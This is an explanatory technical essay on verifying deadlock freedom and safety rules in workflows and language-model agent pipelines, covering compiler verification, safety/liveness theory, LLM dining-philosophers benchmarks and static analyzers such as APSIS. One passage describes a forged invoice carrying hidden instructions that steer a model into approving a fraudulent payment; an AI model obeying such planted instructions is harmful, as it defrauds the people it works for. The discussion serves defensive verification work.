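The plug-in described in *A framework for verifying deadlock and nondeterminism in UML activity diagrams* translates a diagram into CSP, a notation for communicating processes, and checks the result with a tool called FDR. The developers acknowledge that coding mistakes could make the translation inconsistent. To reduce that risk, they wrote tests for the translation before writing its code. Parallelism affects checking time more than size does. A diagram with 27 nodes and no parallel flows took about a quarter of a second to check for deadlock, while one with 32 nodes, some of them parallel splits, took 33 seconds. The plug-in doesn't generate a program, so its check gives no assurance that a program written by hand from the diagram follows it.

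CompCert covers roughly the next step after Dezyne, compiling C into assembly code. The proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, has checked a proof that if CompCert compiles a program, and the program does nothing that the C language leaves undefined, the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source. The proof covers every such program, so nobody has to check individual translations.

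*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) lists what CompCert's correctness theorem does not cover, including the proof checker, the assembler, the linker and some unproved parts of the compiler itself. One of these parts expands instructions for copying a block of memory, and a bug in it produced incorrect code without any warning on four processor architectures. CompCert also does not model concurrency, so the theorem does not cover two programs that wait for each other. Because the compiler preserves behaviour, a C program that hangs will still hang after it is compiled to assembly.

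Proving a translator correct takes a lot of work. Translation validation, which checks each output instead, takes less. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to Copilot, a language that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental aircraft and rovers. For each monitor, the tool proves that the source and the generated C code stay in corresponding states at every step, and so raise the same alarms with the same values. Building the tool took just under a year. On Copilot's own test examples, it exposed several bugs, including a sign function that returned 1 for zero where the language's definition gives 0. The proof covers an intermediate form of the compiled program, so the last steps to machine code still have to be trusted.

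Nuclear power plants use both methods in sequence. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how engineers draw a reactor's protection functions as blocks joined by signal lines. A generator turns the drawing into C. A verifier that shares no source code with the generator then checks that the C has exactly the blocks and connections in the drawing, and that each block runs before the blocks that depend on it. CompCert compiles the program only after this check passes. Berard and Kreckel also wrote a fully proved replacement for the expansion of memory copies, the kind of code in which Monniaux and Boulmé had reported the silent bug.

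All of these methods need a program whose behaviour is fixed before it runs. An agent that reads a plan and decides what to do next has no such program, so whether it follows the plan is a separate problem.

### What code adds

A workflow net leaves open which of several possible transitions fires, but a program has to pick one. *From Event-B to Verified C via HLL* (Ge, Dieumegard and colleagues, 2016) translates models made of guarded events, like CODA's, into C, and its pedestrian crossing example shows how much this choice can matter. The model has three events: turn the pedestrian light green, turn it red, and change the car lights. The generated code tries them in that order and performs the first one whose guard holds. The guard for turning the pedestrian light red is always true, so the code never reaches the third event, and the car lights never change. The program is safe and free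 of deadlock, since the two lights are never green together and some event is always possible, but it is useless to drivers. Its schedule violates van der Aalst's fairness assumption that no option is passed over forever, which does hold for the people in an office.

Programs also contain things that the model may have left out entirely:

- Timeouts: in the net, *pay* has either fired or not. A program that sends a payment order and gets no answer within thirty seconds is in a state that the net lacks, because the bank may or may not have paid. If the program tries again, the supplier may get the money twice. Time caused trouble in the CODA washing machine as well. Its controller sends the lock signal, waits three time units and, if the door still registers as closed, assumes that it is locked. A model checker found a run in which the user closes the door and opens it again in no time at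 all, just before it locks. The designers removed the fault by adding a minimum delay to the closing of the door, which is an assumption about real doors.

- Exceptions and crashes: adding two whole numbers always gives a result in Copilot, but in C the outcome is undefined if the sum is too large for its type. The tool that Scott and colleagues built therefore also checks that the generated code is free of undefined behaviour.

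- Queue limits: a sender that finds the queue full can wait, which may cause a deadlock, or report an error, which may end the program. MPI has a kind of send for each. The designer may also not know how much space is enough. *On the Complexity of Buffer Allocation in Message Passing Systems* is about programs that need an unknown number of buffers to avoid deadlock.

- Conditions on data: in code, every condition at a choice may turn out false, as with the invoice for exactly $1,000. The UML plug-in includes the conditions in its translation, so there a decision with no true condition is a deadlock that the checker can find.

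An engineer can put such details into the model and check it again, but the model will then have more states. Ge and colleagues add the schedule, which fixes the order of events, before they check for deadlock and prove the C code equivalent to the scheduled model. For a small robot that has to avoid collisions, checking 42 safety properties, four liveness properties and freedom from deadlock took four seconds, and the equivalence proof took three. Programmers wrote about a third of the 1,800 lines of C by hand. The proof covered their functions too, but not the functions that exchange values with the robot's surroundings. In the invoice process, the corresponding functions would be the ones that read the mailbox and instruct the bank.

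## Freedom from deadlock is not freedom from harm

A program can follow a deadlock-free model of the invoice process exactly and still send money to the wrong person. In that case, the Translation premise and the checker's guarantee both hold. The Property premise fails, because it requires the checked property to be the one that matters to the firm.

### Two kinds of requirement

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides what a programmer may want to prove about concurrent programs into safety and liveness properties. A safety property states that something will not happen, for example that the firm never pays an unapproved invoice. A liveness property states that something must happen, for example that the firm eventually pays every approved invoice. In a later note on the paper, Lamport says he took both terms from Petri net theory, where their formal meanings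 are very different.

Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave exact definitions in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states. If a program finishes, its last state repeats forever. A property P is a set of executions, and a program has the property if all its executions are in the set. Let α stand for a finite beginning of an execution and β for an infinite continuation.

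- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a beginning α such that αβ is outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if every α has some β such that αβ is in P.

If the firm sends an unapproved payment, nothing that happens later can undo the violation, and the firm's log records the step at which it occurred. But no finite log is enough to prove that the firm will never pay an approved invoice, because it might still pay tomorrow. Adding a deadline turns this requirement into a safety property, because a violation of "pay within 30 days" can be detected on day 31.

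Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. To outline the proof for a property P, let S contain every execution whose finite beginnings can all be extended to executions in P. S is a safety property. Let L contain P and everything outside S, so that any execution in both S and L is in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning can be extended to an execution in L. If some continuation is in P, it is also in L. If none is, every continuation is outside S and therefore in L. For the invoice agent, "pay this invoice, but only after approval" splits into "no payment before approval" and "a payment eventually happens".

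Alpern and Schneider list freedom from deadlock among the safety properties, with the stuck state as the bad thing. Their executions record states, so a deadlock is visible as soon as the program reaches the stuck state. Traces record only actions, which is why the program that does nothing passes the trace comparison although it is stuck from the start. Proper completion, the part of workflow soundness that forbids leftover tokens, is also a safety property because a violation is visible as soon as the workflow reaches the bad state.

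The option to complete is neither safety nor liveness, because it isn't a property of single executions. In a workflow where *verify* leads either back to *analyze* or on to the end, completion is always possible. Deleting the way to the end gives the loop behind the $47,000 bill, where the only run left alternates between the two steps forever. That run already existed before the deletion, so any property of single runs that held before must still hold, yet completion has become impossible. In *A Holistic Approach for Soundness Verification of Decision-Aware Process Models (extended version)*, de Leoni, Felli and Montali (2018) likewise say that rules in linear temporal logic, a common language for requirements on single runs, cannot express workflow soundness. "Every case does complete" is a liveness property, and van der Aalst needed his fairness assumption to derive it from soundness.

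### A sound workflow that pays a fraudster

Suppose the invoice agent reads an invoice, matches it to a purchase order, asks for approval and pays, in that order. A fraudster sends an invoice that copies the number and amount of a real purchase order but gives a different bank account. The match succeeds, the manager approves, and the agent pays the fraudster, even though the workflow is sound and the case completed cleanly.

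Removing the safeguards wouldn't change the result of the check. A workflow that goes straight from *read* to *pay* is also sound, and it has fewer joins that could go wrong. Van der Aalst and colleagues describe workflow soundness as the absence of anomalies that a checker can detect "without domain knowledge". The same checker can therefore serve an insurer and a travel agency, but it also treats a bank transfer and a calendar entry as the same kind of thing.

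Conversely, the deadlocked invoice process never makes a payment, so it satisfies any rule that only forbids payments. Neither freedom from deadlock nor freedom from harm implies the other, so a firm that wants its suppliers paid and its money safe has to check for both.

### When a prohibition causes a deadlock

The two properties can also conflict, because a prohibition meant to prevent harm can remove the only way forward. Basin, Burri and Karjoth (2012) show this in *Obstruction-free Authorization Enforcement* with three abstract tasks, which could stand for matching an invoice and then either paying it or returning it to the supplier. Alice may do all three tasks, but Bob may only match. To prevent fraud, whoever matches an invoice must not also pay it. If Alice matches the invoice, neither of them can pay it, so it can only go back to the supplier, even if it is correct.

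Basin and colleagues call this an obstruction, meaning that the case can continue, but with fewer options than the workflow's designer intended. Without the return step, it would be a deadlock. Adding a rule that Alice may not match solves the problem, because Bob then has to do it and Alice can pay. Deciding whether a workflow's rules can be enforced without any obstruction is possible in principle but NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

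dos Santos and Ranise (2017), in *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems*, review two decades of work on whether a firm has enough authorized people to finish a workflow without breaking its rules, and whether it still would if some of them were absent. When a case does get stuck, an administrator can grant someone an extra permission, which violates the policy, or cancel the case, which interrupts the business.

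AI agents make this situation more likely if one agent does several people's work under a single identity. A rule that one identity must match an invoice and a different one must pay it would then leave every invoice unpaid, and dropping the rule would remove the protection against fraud. Dantas and colleagues report a related problem in tool-using agents, where blocking unsafe actions left few tasks completed safely.

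### Which plans can deadlock

A plan that is a plain list of actions, (a₁, …, aₙ), cannot deadlock in the model. As a workflow net, it is a row of n transitions that pass along a single token. The net has n + 1 markings, each leading to the next, and the last is completion. It is therefore sound whatever the actions are, even if they are "read the invoice, delete all backups, pay", so the check gives no information about the plan.

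A workflow with choices and loops is still easy to check as long as nothing runs in parallel. There is only one token, and each transition needs only that token. The case can fail to finish only if it can reach a step with no path to the end. An ordinary graph search finds such steps, and would have found the $47,000 loop.

Parallel branches make the deadlock check informative, because a join can wait for a branch that never arrives. Several agents working with the same resources do too. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) gives the four classical conditions for a deadlock over resources:

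- Mutual exclusion: a task has exclusive control of the resources it uses.
- Hold and wait: a task keeps what it has while it waits for more.
- No preemption: nobody can take a resource away before the task is finished.
- Circular wait: each task in a ring holds something that the next one needs.

Suppose one agent, to pay an invoice, locks the supplier's record and then the payment ledger, and releases both when it finishes. Another agent, to correct the supplier's bank details, locks the ledger first and then the record. Each plan is a simple list of steps and passes the check on its own. When the two run together, they can reach 13 combinations of positions in their plans, and in one of them each agent holds one lock while waiting for the other's. If both agents lock the record first, there are 12 reachable combinations and no deadlock, because a circular wait can't form. A gate that checks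 each new plan separately would approve both of the original plans, so to catch the deadlock it has to check the new plan in combination with those already running.

Another approach is to design the agents' runtime so that circular waits are impossible. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a runtime in which an agent that asks others for something goes to sleep, and the agents it asks wake up and stop waiting for anyone. Every new wait is therefore for an agent that is waiting for nobody, so a circular wait cannot form. The argument assumes that the program changes state only in the permitted ways, even when several events coincide. The paper says only that version 0.1.0 "appears to accomplish this", so the Translation premise remains open.

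### Language models as dining philosophers

Researchers have also measured how often language-model agents deadlock, using a puzzle that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone picks up the left fork at once, nobody can eat.

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had five separate instances of the same language model act as the dining philosophers. In each of up to 30 rounds, each philosopher reads a description of its two forks and grabs the left fork, grabs the right fork, releases what it holds, or waits. A philosopher who holds both forks at the end of a round eats and puts them down. A comparison group chose legal actions at random. Each percentage comes from 20 or 30 episodes in which the philosophers did not communicate.

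| Model | Deadlocks when all act at once | Deadlocks when they take turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0% |
| Random choice | 13.3% | 0% |

When all agents act at once, every model deadlocks more often than random choice, although the gap for GPT-5.2 is within the margin of error. Identical agents in identical positions tend to make the same move, which is the worst thing they can do here, while random choices break the symmetry. Taking turns also breaks it. Claude's failures in that mode were timeouts, which DPBench counts as deadlocks. They happened because Claude waited on about 36% of its moves, compared with 11% for Gemini.

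When all philosophers acted at once, Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked 90% of the time. Adding a paragraph to the prompt that told even-numbered philosophers to grab the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left reduced the deadlock rate to zero. So did three rounds of messages before each move, although the agents carried out their announced move only 76.2% of the time. A single round of messages only lowered it to 86.7%. With ten philosophers instead of five, the deadlock rate fell to 10%.

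These are not deadlocks in the strict sense used for workflows. A checker that explored every legal move would find that the meal can continue from every state, because a philosopher can always release a fork. DPBench records a deadlock as soon as every fork is taken and no philosopher has two, even if someone might release one in the next round. The table's rules would therefore pass a check for strict deadlock, but Gemini's choice of moves would still lead to a recorded deadlock nine times out of ten.

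*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) is a follow-up with newer models. It gave each philosopher five turns, in shuffled order, and made eating a separate action. With five philosophers, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53.3%. Because the rules changed, these rates can't be reliably compared with the earlier ones.

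Mistral-Small 24B, a smaller model, gave the most useful result for the Property premise. It deadlocked in only 16.7% of episodes, but its philosophers never ate. The study's scoring formula gave one point for avoiding deadlock and at most half a point for meals, with small deductions for uneven meals and idling. Mistral scored 0.827, close to the 0.866 of Claude Opus 4.7, whose philosophers ate about 2.6 meals per episode between them. In a side experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 1.0, the full point for avoiding deadlock, in all nine setups. The software could not parse any of its output as an action, so its philosophers never picked up a fork and could not deadlock.

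### Checking a rule about payments

The exhaustive search of a finite graph that finds deadlocks can also check a rule about harm. Vardi and Wolper (1986) gave the general method in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification (Preliminary Report)*. For any rule in temporal logic, one can build an automaton, a simple machine that goes through a run step by step and accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the rule. The checker then combines the automaton with the program.

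The rule "no payment before approval" needs an automaton with only two states, *closed* and *open*. It starts in *closed*, and *approve* moves it to *open*. All other actions leave the state unchanged. A *pay* is a violation only in *closed*.

An example workflow graph has five nodes, connected by arrows in this order: *read*, *match*, *approve*, *pay* and *end*. The designer has added a shortcut from *match* straight to *pay*, intended for small invoices from regular suppliers. The graph passes the workflow soundness check because nothing runs in parallel and every node has a path to *end*.

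To check the rule, the checker searches pairs made up of a node and the state of the automaton after that node's action. Five nodes and two states give at most ten pairs. The search starts at (*read*, *closed*) and follows every arrow:

| From this pair | Along the arrow to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (*read*, *closed*) | *match* | (*match*, *closed*) |
| (*match*, *closed*) | *approve* | (*approve*, *open*) |
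| (*match*, *closed*) | *pay* | violation |
| (*approve*, *open*) | *pay* | (*pay*, *open*) |
| (*pay*, *open*) | *end* | (*end*, *open*) |

The checker reports the run *read*, *match*, *pay* as a counterexample. It needs the pairs because whether reaching *pay* breaks the rule depends on how the case got there. If the designer deletes the shortcut, the search reaches the same five pairs without a violation and stops, so every run of the graph satisfies the rule. This conclusion holds even for graphs with loops and infinitely many runs, because any violation of a safety property shows up in a finite run. Removing the steps between repeat visits to a pair leaves a violating run that visits no pair twice, which the search cannot miss.

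In a net with parallel branches, the search goes through markings instead of nodes. In the double-payment net, the search would report a violation at the third step, when *pay* fires while the approval request is still open.

The result depends on how the firm words its rule. Suppose the designer adds an arrow from *pay* back to *pay*, so that the program tries again when the bank doesn't answer. The search goes from (*pay*, *open*) to (*pay*, *open*) and finds no violation, because an approval came before each payment. But the agent could pay five times on one approval. If the firm wants a separate approval for each payment, the automaton has to return to *closed* after every *pay*. The checker then reports the path *read*, *match*, *approve*, *pay*, *pay* as a violation.

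A liveness rule such as "every approved invoice eventually gets paid" needs a different search. The checker looks for a way the case could end, or a loop the workflow could repeat forever, with an approved invoice still unpaid. A fairness assumption might rule out some of these loops.

Designers can also use the automaton to block actions instead of repairing the graph. The combined system then does only what both the workflow and the rule allow, which can reintroduce deadlocks. If the shortcut were the only arrow out of *match*, blocking the payment would leave the case stuck at (*match*, *closed*). The checker should therefore search the pairs for deadlocks as well. Tools that apply the construction to AI agent frameworks can use the same graph for both searches.

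### What the label "pay" leaves out

In the five-node graph, *approve* and *pay* are only names. If the manager approves $800 for one supplier and the agent pays $8,000 to another, the run still satisfies the rule, because the automaton has no record of what the manager approved. Finer labels help somewhat. The firm could distinguish *pay known account* from *pay new account* and require a second approval for new accounts. But a program would then have to label every real payment correctly, and the check would be worthless for any payment it mislabeled.

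Data-aware process checking adds data to the model. De Leoni and colleagues use Data Petri nets, in which each transition can read and write variables and can fire only if a condition on them holds. In their example, a bank checks a loan request, then opens the loan and informs the customer in parallel. Opening the loan requires a positive decision, so if the bank has rejected the request, that branch can never finish and the case hangs. Checking a net without the data would miss this, because nothing in that net would stop the bank from opening the loan.

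An amount can take infinitely many values, so there are infinitely many states to check. If transitions can also do arithmetic on the variables, soundness is undecidable in general, because the net can simulate any computer program. De Leoni and colleagues found that soundness can be decided for a class of nets whose conditions only compare a variable with fixed values. With k fixed values, a numerical variable has at most 2k + 1 ranges to consider, which are the k values themselves and the gaps around them. Every value in a range gives the same results in the conditions, so the checker tries one representative of each range.

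This is enough to find the earlier fault that leaves an invoice for exactly $1,000 stuck. There is one fixed value, so the checker needs only three amounts, for example $500, $1,000 and $1,500, and it reports the stuck invoice when it tries $1,000.

A firm would most like to check that the account paid is the account approved. That rule compares two variables, so it falls outside this class. In *Soundness of Data-Aware Processes with Arithmetic Conditions*, Felli, Montali and Winkler (2022) extend the soundness check to conditions with arithmetic, such as a limit on the sum of two invoices. They use SMT solvers, programs that determine whether a set of conditions can all be true at once, and they tested a prototype on examples from the literature and their variants.

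Even when the model includes the data, the net doesn't show how the steps produce the values. In the loan example, the step that assesses the request may set the decision to true or false, and the checker explores both. It can establish that the bank never opens a loan after a "false", but not that "true" was the right answer for a particular customer. That depends on the person or program that gave the answer, which in the invoice agent may be a language model reading a forged invoice.

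## Fixed workflows with language models inside the steps

When a developer fixes the order of the steps in code, a checker can examine a finite graph before the workflow runs. A language model may still decide which path each invoice takes. Suppose that after *match*, a model compares the invoice with the purchase order and sends it either to the manager (*approve*) or back to the supplier (*return*). *Approve* leads to *pay*, and both *pay* and *return* lead to *end*. Nobody can list in advance which invoices the model will return.

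Many agents have no fixed graph to check. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites a survey in which 42 of 70 open-source agent projects used some variant of the unstructured loop, where the model picks each next action. The other 28 projects might have a fixed graph.

### Replacing the model's decision with a free choice

The checker replaces the language model's decision with a free choice among the declared next steps, so it does not have to predict what the model will decide. After *match*, for example, a case may go to *approve* or to *return*, whatever the invoice contains. Van der Aalst treated office workers' decisions in the same way. Chen and colleagues' analyzer for agent workflows looks up every possible target of a routing step and treats the choice among them as open.

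The resulting graph is an over-approximation, a model that allows every behaviour of the real system and perhaps more:

runs(system) ⊆ paths(graph)

As with trace refinement, if no path through the graph reaches *pay* without passing *approve*, no run of the system does either.

This conclusion holds for any language model, including one that follows instructions hidden in a forged invoice. Such an invoice might get the model to choose *approve* when it should have chosen *return*, but it cannot make *pay* happen without *approve*. The check does not establish whether the manager will spot the forgery. The firm can also switch to a newer model without repeating the check, as long as the graph stays the same. Testing cannot provide the same assurance, because a thousand test invoices show only how one model handled those invoices.

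Free choice also keeps the check fast. A graph made only of free choices, parallel splits and the matching joins is a free-choice net, and checking such a net takes polynomial time.

### What the graph has to include

The inclusion fails if the real workflow can take a step that the graph lacks. In LangGraph, a widely used library for building agent workflows, a developer creates a branch by supplying a function that returns the name of the next step. According to LangChain's reference page for *add_conditional_edges*, unless the developer declares the possible results, the graph is drawn as if the branch could lead to any node. This assumption is safe for a checker, but it makes the result nearly useless. The graph would include an arrow from *match* to *pay*, so the checker would report a possible unapproved payment even if the function never returns *pay*.

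Declaring the targets removes the false alarm, provided the program refuses any name not on the list. Chen and colleagues found that the routing function in LangChain's own code for creating agents could return a step missing from the list, which crashed the program. In the invoice process, a crash like this would keep the money safe but leave the invoice unpaid.

The graph also has to show everything each step can do. If the model in the *match* step has access to the bank, it can pay from inside *match*, and the graph won't show that payment. The developer can prevent this by giving the payment tool only to *pay*.

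Following the arrows covers every run only if one step runs at a time. For example, one branch might update a supplier's bank details while a parallel branch pays the supplier's invoice. No path through the drawing contains both steps, yet a run may update the details and then pay into the new account. To find such runs, the checker has to search through markings, as it would for a Petri net.

Finally, the program that extracts the graph from the code has to do so faithfully. *Agentproof* defines an extraction as correct if every node corresponds to a real step, every real step appears as a node, and an arrow joins two nodes exactly when the workflow permits that transition. For a safety rule, a missing arrow is worse than a surplus one, because it can hide a violation, while a surplus arrow can only cause a false alarm. Some frameworks also let a workflow change its graph while it runs,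 and the earlier result then no longer applies.

### When the graph offers a choice that does not exist

Assuming free choice is safe when checking whether something bad can happen, but it can wrongly show that a case can finish, as with the invoice for exactly $1,000. Sidorova, Stahl and Trčka (2010), in *Workflow Soundness Revisited*, give the example of a loop whose exit opens only if a condition on the data is true. A checker that ignores the data reports that the workflow is sound, but if the data never satisfy the condition, no case finishes.

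Parallel branches can also get stuck in this way. In the loan process that de Leoni and colleagues describe, both branches get stuck when the bank rejects a request for less than 10,000 euros. Freedom from deadlock therefore carries over from the graph to the real workflow only if at least one declared next step is available at every choice when the workflow runs. When a language model makes the choice, the program must turn every possible answer into one of the declared steps. A developer could ensure this with a default branch that sends unrecognizable answers to a person. This does not ensure that a loop ends, because a model that always has a valid next step can still choose to repeat the loop.

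Free choice also produces false alarms. In another example from Sidorova and colleagues, a shipping company sends expensive goods by express and gives the customer a bonus, but sends cheaper goods by standard shipping with no bonus. Two departments make these decisions in parallel, but both apply the same test to the same price. A checker that ignores the data also tests express shipping without a bonus, which gets stuck at the final step, so it reports a sound workflow as unsound.

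They solve this by keeping each condition in the model as a fact that may be true or false, without modelling the actual prices. The checker can then report that the workflow is sound for all data, that it is unsound for all data, or that the answer depends on the data. If both departments use the same condition, the shipping process is sound. If their conditions might differ, the checker reports that it cannot determine whether the process is sound.

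This distinction matters for language models because two calls to a model can give different answers to the same question. If the shipper's departments each asked a model whether the price was high, express shipping without a bonus could occur, and the alarm would be justified. If the workflow called the model once, stored the answer and used it in both places, the alarm would again be false.

### Extracting a graph and checking its shape

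*Agentproof*, published in March 2026, describes a tool that extracts graphs from four agent frameworks, each of which represents workflows differently. A LangGraph developer adds nodes and arrows one by one. In CrewAI, the developer supplies a list of tasks and chooses a sequential or hierarchical mode. AutoGen arranges agents in a group conversation, and Google's Agent Development Kit nests them in sequences, parallel groups and loops. The tool turns all of these into one kind of graph, with labels that distinguish model calls, tools, routers and human steps. It then runs six structural checks:

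- The start leads to every exit.
- Every node that a case can reach has a path to an exit.
- Every node except an exit has an outgoing arrow.
- Every arrow out of a router is conditional.
- The graph contains a human step, if the firm requires one.
- Every tool node declares its tools.

For example, an agent might sort emails into urgent and normal, draft replies and send them. A developer adds a drafting step for normal emails but forgets to connect it to *send*, so those emails silently stop there. The tool reports the path to the stuck step before the agent handles any mail. A program that only monitors the running agent could not detect the fault until a normal email arrived.

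The first three checks resemble workflow soundness, but they treat a run as a single path and do not track tokens. They would miss the earlier deadlock, where *read* sends an invoice to either *match* or *approve* but *pay* waits for both, because every node in that drawing has a path to the end. They would also miss the double payment.

The basic human-step check is weak because a human step anywhere in the graph satisfies it, even one that comes after the payment. A much more useful optional version removes all human steps from the graph and tests whether a case can still reach a sensitive tool. The five-node invoice graph passes this test without a shortcut from *match* to *pay*, but fails with one, because *pay* is still reachable after *approve* is removed.

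For other rules, the tool combines the graph with an automaton, as in Vardi and Wolper's method, and offers seven forms in which to write a rule. None of the seven directly expresses "no payment before approval". The example rule for approving software deployments, *deploy → F approve*, requires an approval after the deployment. The automaton for this form, as the paper defines it, detects a violation only when a second deployment happens before the approval, so a workflow that deploys once and never asks for approval would pass. If a firm copied this rule for its payments, the tool would search correctly but check the wrong property.

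Extraction can also introduce errors. The tool identified every node and arrow correctly in 27 test cases, but these used simplified stand-ins for the frameworks instead of real projects. In LangGraph workflows, the tool recognizes a human step by the word "human" in its name. It would mistake a step called *manager_approval* for a model call and raise a false alarm. It might also count *humanize_reply*, a step in which a model rewrites text, as a human reviewer.

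The tool's developers tried it on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes each, which they had written to include common mistakes. Five had structural defects and ten had no human step, although some of those ten arguably did not need one. The test shows that the tool can find such defects, but not how common they are, because the developers had put them there. Searching the graph also revealed a missing review that ten random simulated runs of the same workflow had not.

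The structural checks are fast enough for production workflows. They took about 105 milliseconds on a generated graph with 5,000 nodes, far more than the team had seen in any production workflow. The team did not measure how often the tool flags a path that cannot occur in practice.

### Bugs from real projects

Chen and colleagues (November 2026) collected 861 bug reports from developers about 13 frameworks and classified 783 as workflow bugs, caused by how the developer had connected the steps. Only about a quarter of these were visible in the shape of the graph, such as an arrow to a step that does not exist. The rest depended on how the steps behave.

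Suppose a fraud check and the match against the purchase order run in parallel, and the fraud check writes "suspicious" to a field called *status* while the match writes "ok" to the same field. In LangGraph, the developer can give each field a rule for merging simultaneous results. Without a rule, the run may abort, or one result may silently overwrite the other. If "ok" overwrites "suspicious", the firm could pay a suspicious invoice even though the graph has the right steps in the right order.

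The analyzer, APSIS, therefore adds behavioural information to the graph, such as which inputs a step must have, how each field merges results and which role a step plays. It then searches for twelve kinds of fault. One kind includes joins whose incoming branches can never all arrive, the classic deadlock of workflow nets. If APSIS cannot determine where an arrow leads, it treats the arrow as unsafe.

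The team assembled 135 pairs of workflows from six frameworks for the evaluation. Each pair contains a faulty workflow and the version the project's maintainers accepted as a fix.

| Method | Faulty workflows detected | Fixed workflows wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The frameworks' own checks | 0% | 0% |
| CodeQL, a general code analyzer | 7% | 3% |
| CodeQL with added rules for graphs | 17% | 6% |
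| Language models as judges (three models) | 77–88% | 49–67% |
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |

Ninety-one percent of the alarms APSIS raised were correct. When the researchers restricted it to structural patterns, it detected only 50% of the faulty workflows. Adding information about behaviour helped it detect 46 more bugs, with the largest gains for lost or overwritten data and for workflows that stall or never stop.

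The frameworks' own checks scored zero partly because of how the benchmark was put together. It consists of bugs that those checks had missed, since a developer who gets an error message while assembling a workflow usually fixes the mistake instead of reporting it. LangChain's *graph api* documentation lists a check for orphaned nodes as part of compilation, yet the bug reports include a LangGraph workflow that compiled without an error even though one of its steps was not connected to the rest. The score shows that the built-in checks miss many faults, but it doesn't show that they catch none.

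The benchmark also favours static analysis. The researchers kept only bugs that are visible in the graph or its labels and that they could reproduce from a small example. They designed the fault categories after studying 31 reports from the same collection, so APSIS may perform worse on unfamiliar kinds of bug. The 91% figure depends on half of the workflows being faulty. If one in ten were faulty and APSIS kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, just over half of its alarms would be correct.

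The three language models in the comparison, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4, detected about as many faulty workflows as APSIS did. But they also flagged half or more of the repaired workflows, so developers would soon learn to ignore their warnings. When a detection counted only if the model also named the right category of fault, the models' detection rate fell to between 39% and 44%.

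APSIS raised the most false alarms about routing, wrongly flagging 20% of the fixed workflows. Free choice may explain some of these, because a graph can contain a combination of branches that the program never takes.

The strongest evidence for APSIS comes from outside the benchmark. The team applied it to more than 40 active open-source projects and found 36 previously unknown bugs. The maintainers had fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. The team does not report how many false alarms the tool raised.

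Several of the bugs closely match the faults in the invoice examples. In an NVIDIA toolkit, a developer had connected four parallel branches to the next step with four separate arrows instead of a join, so the step ran repeatedly, as in the double-payment fault. In the OctoBot project, runs stored their identifiers in the same slot, so an approval could resume the wrong run. In an invoice process, the manager could approve one invoice and the agent could pay another. In a third project, the workflow returned its final revision without sending it to the reviewer.

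A clean result from APSIS gives less assurance than an exhaustive search that finds no violations of a stated rule, because APSIS checks for only twelve known kinds of fault and missed about one in six of the benchmark's bugs. A firm can search exhaustively for payments without approval and use APSIS to find mistakes that nobody thought to write a rule for.

### How agent workflows differ from office processes

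Chen and colleagues relate their fault categories to older research on business processes. If a checker treats a router's decision as a free choice, stalled workflows and misdirected cases correspond to violations of workflow soundness. Data faults and excessive permissions also have counterparts in that research. The main difference is that the designer of an office process usually decides beforehand what happens, while an agent workflow leaves some of those decisions to a language model.

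| Aspect | Typical office process | Agent workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Next step | The designer fixes the possible targets | The model may return the name of the next step, and the name may match no step |
| End of a loop | The designer writes a condition on the case data | The loop may end only on a value that the model produces |
| Authority | A person or program performs each task in an assigned role | The model chooses its own tool calls |
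| Shared data | A field holds one value, so simultaneous writes conflict | Each field has a merge rule, so simultaneous writes combine or one is lost |

Free choice only partly addresses the first difference. It covers every decision among the declared steps, but a name that matches no step is outside the graph, so APSIS separately checks the names a router can return against the existing steps. The developer has to add an explicit limit for loops.

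In an office, a clerk who matches invoices cannot release money because the bank will not accept the clerk's signature. In an agent workflow, a step's authority is limited by the list of tools it can use, so an analyst has to check those lists as well as the arrows between steps. One APSIS pattern flags any step that is meant only to coordinate other agents but also has its own tools.

### Contracts on the steps

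A graph with the right arrows can still fail because a step lacks the information it needs. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each step a contract made up of preconditions, which must hold before the step starts, and postconditions, which should hold when it ends. Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, then verifies that the earlier steps and the initial inputs together satisfy every precondition.

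In one of their examples, an agent repairs a software bug, and a later step verifies the repair. The verifying step needs details of what the agent changed, but the workflow starts each step in a fresh conversation and doesn't pass those details on. The steps are in a sensible order, so a check of the arrows alone finds nothing wrong. Similarly, a *pay* step might need an approved account number when the *approve* step records only "yes".

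The verification rests on an assumption that the researchers call *LLMExec*. If Π stands for the facts established so far, the assumption for each step *s* is:

if Π ⊨ pre(s), then the model can produce a result Π′ with Π′ ⊨ post(s)

*LLMExec* assumes that a model can do what a step requires if it has what it needs. Free choice does the opposite, allowing for any decision the model might make. Under *LLMExec*, the check shows whether the steps would fit together if each one went well, so a workflow that passes may still fail often. If each of ten steps fulfilled its contract 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten would succeed in only about 60% of cases. Wang and colleagues therefore also examine completed runs to find the step that broke its contract.

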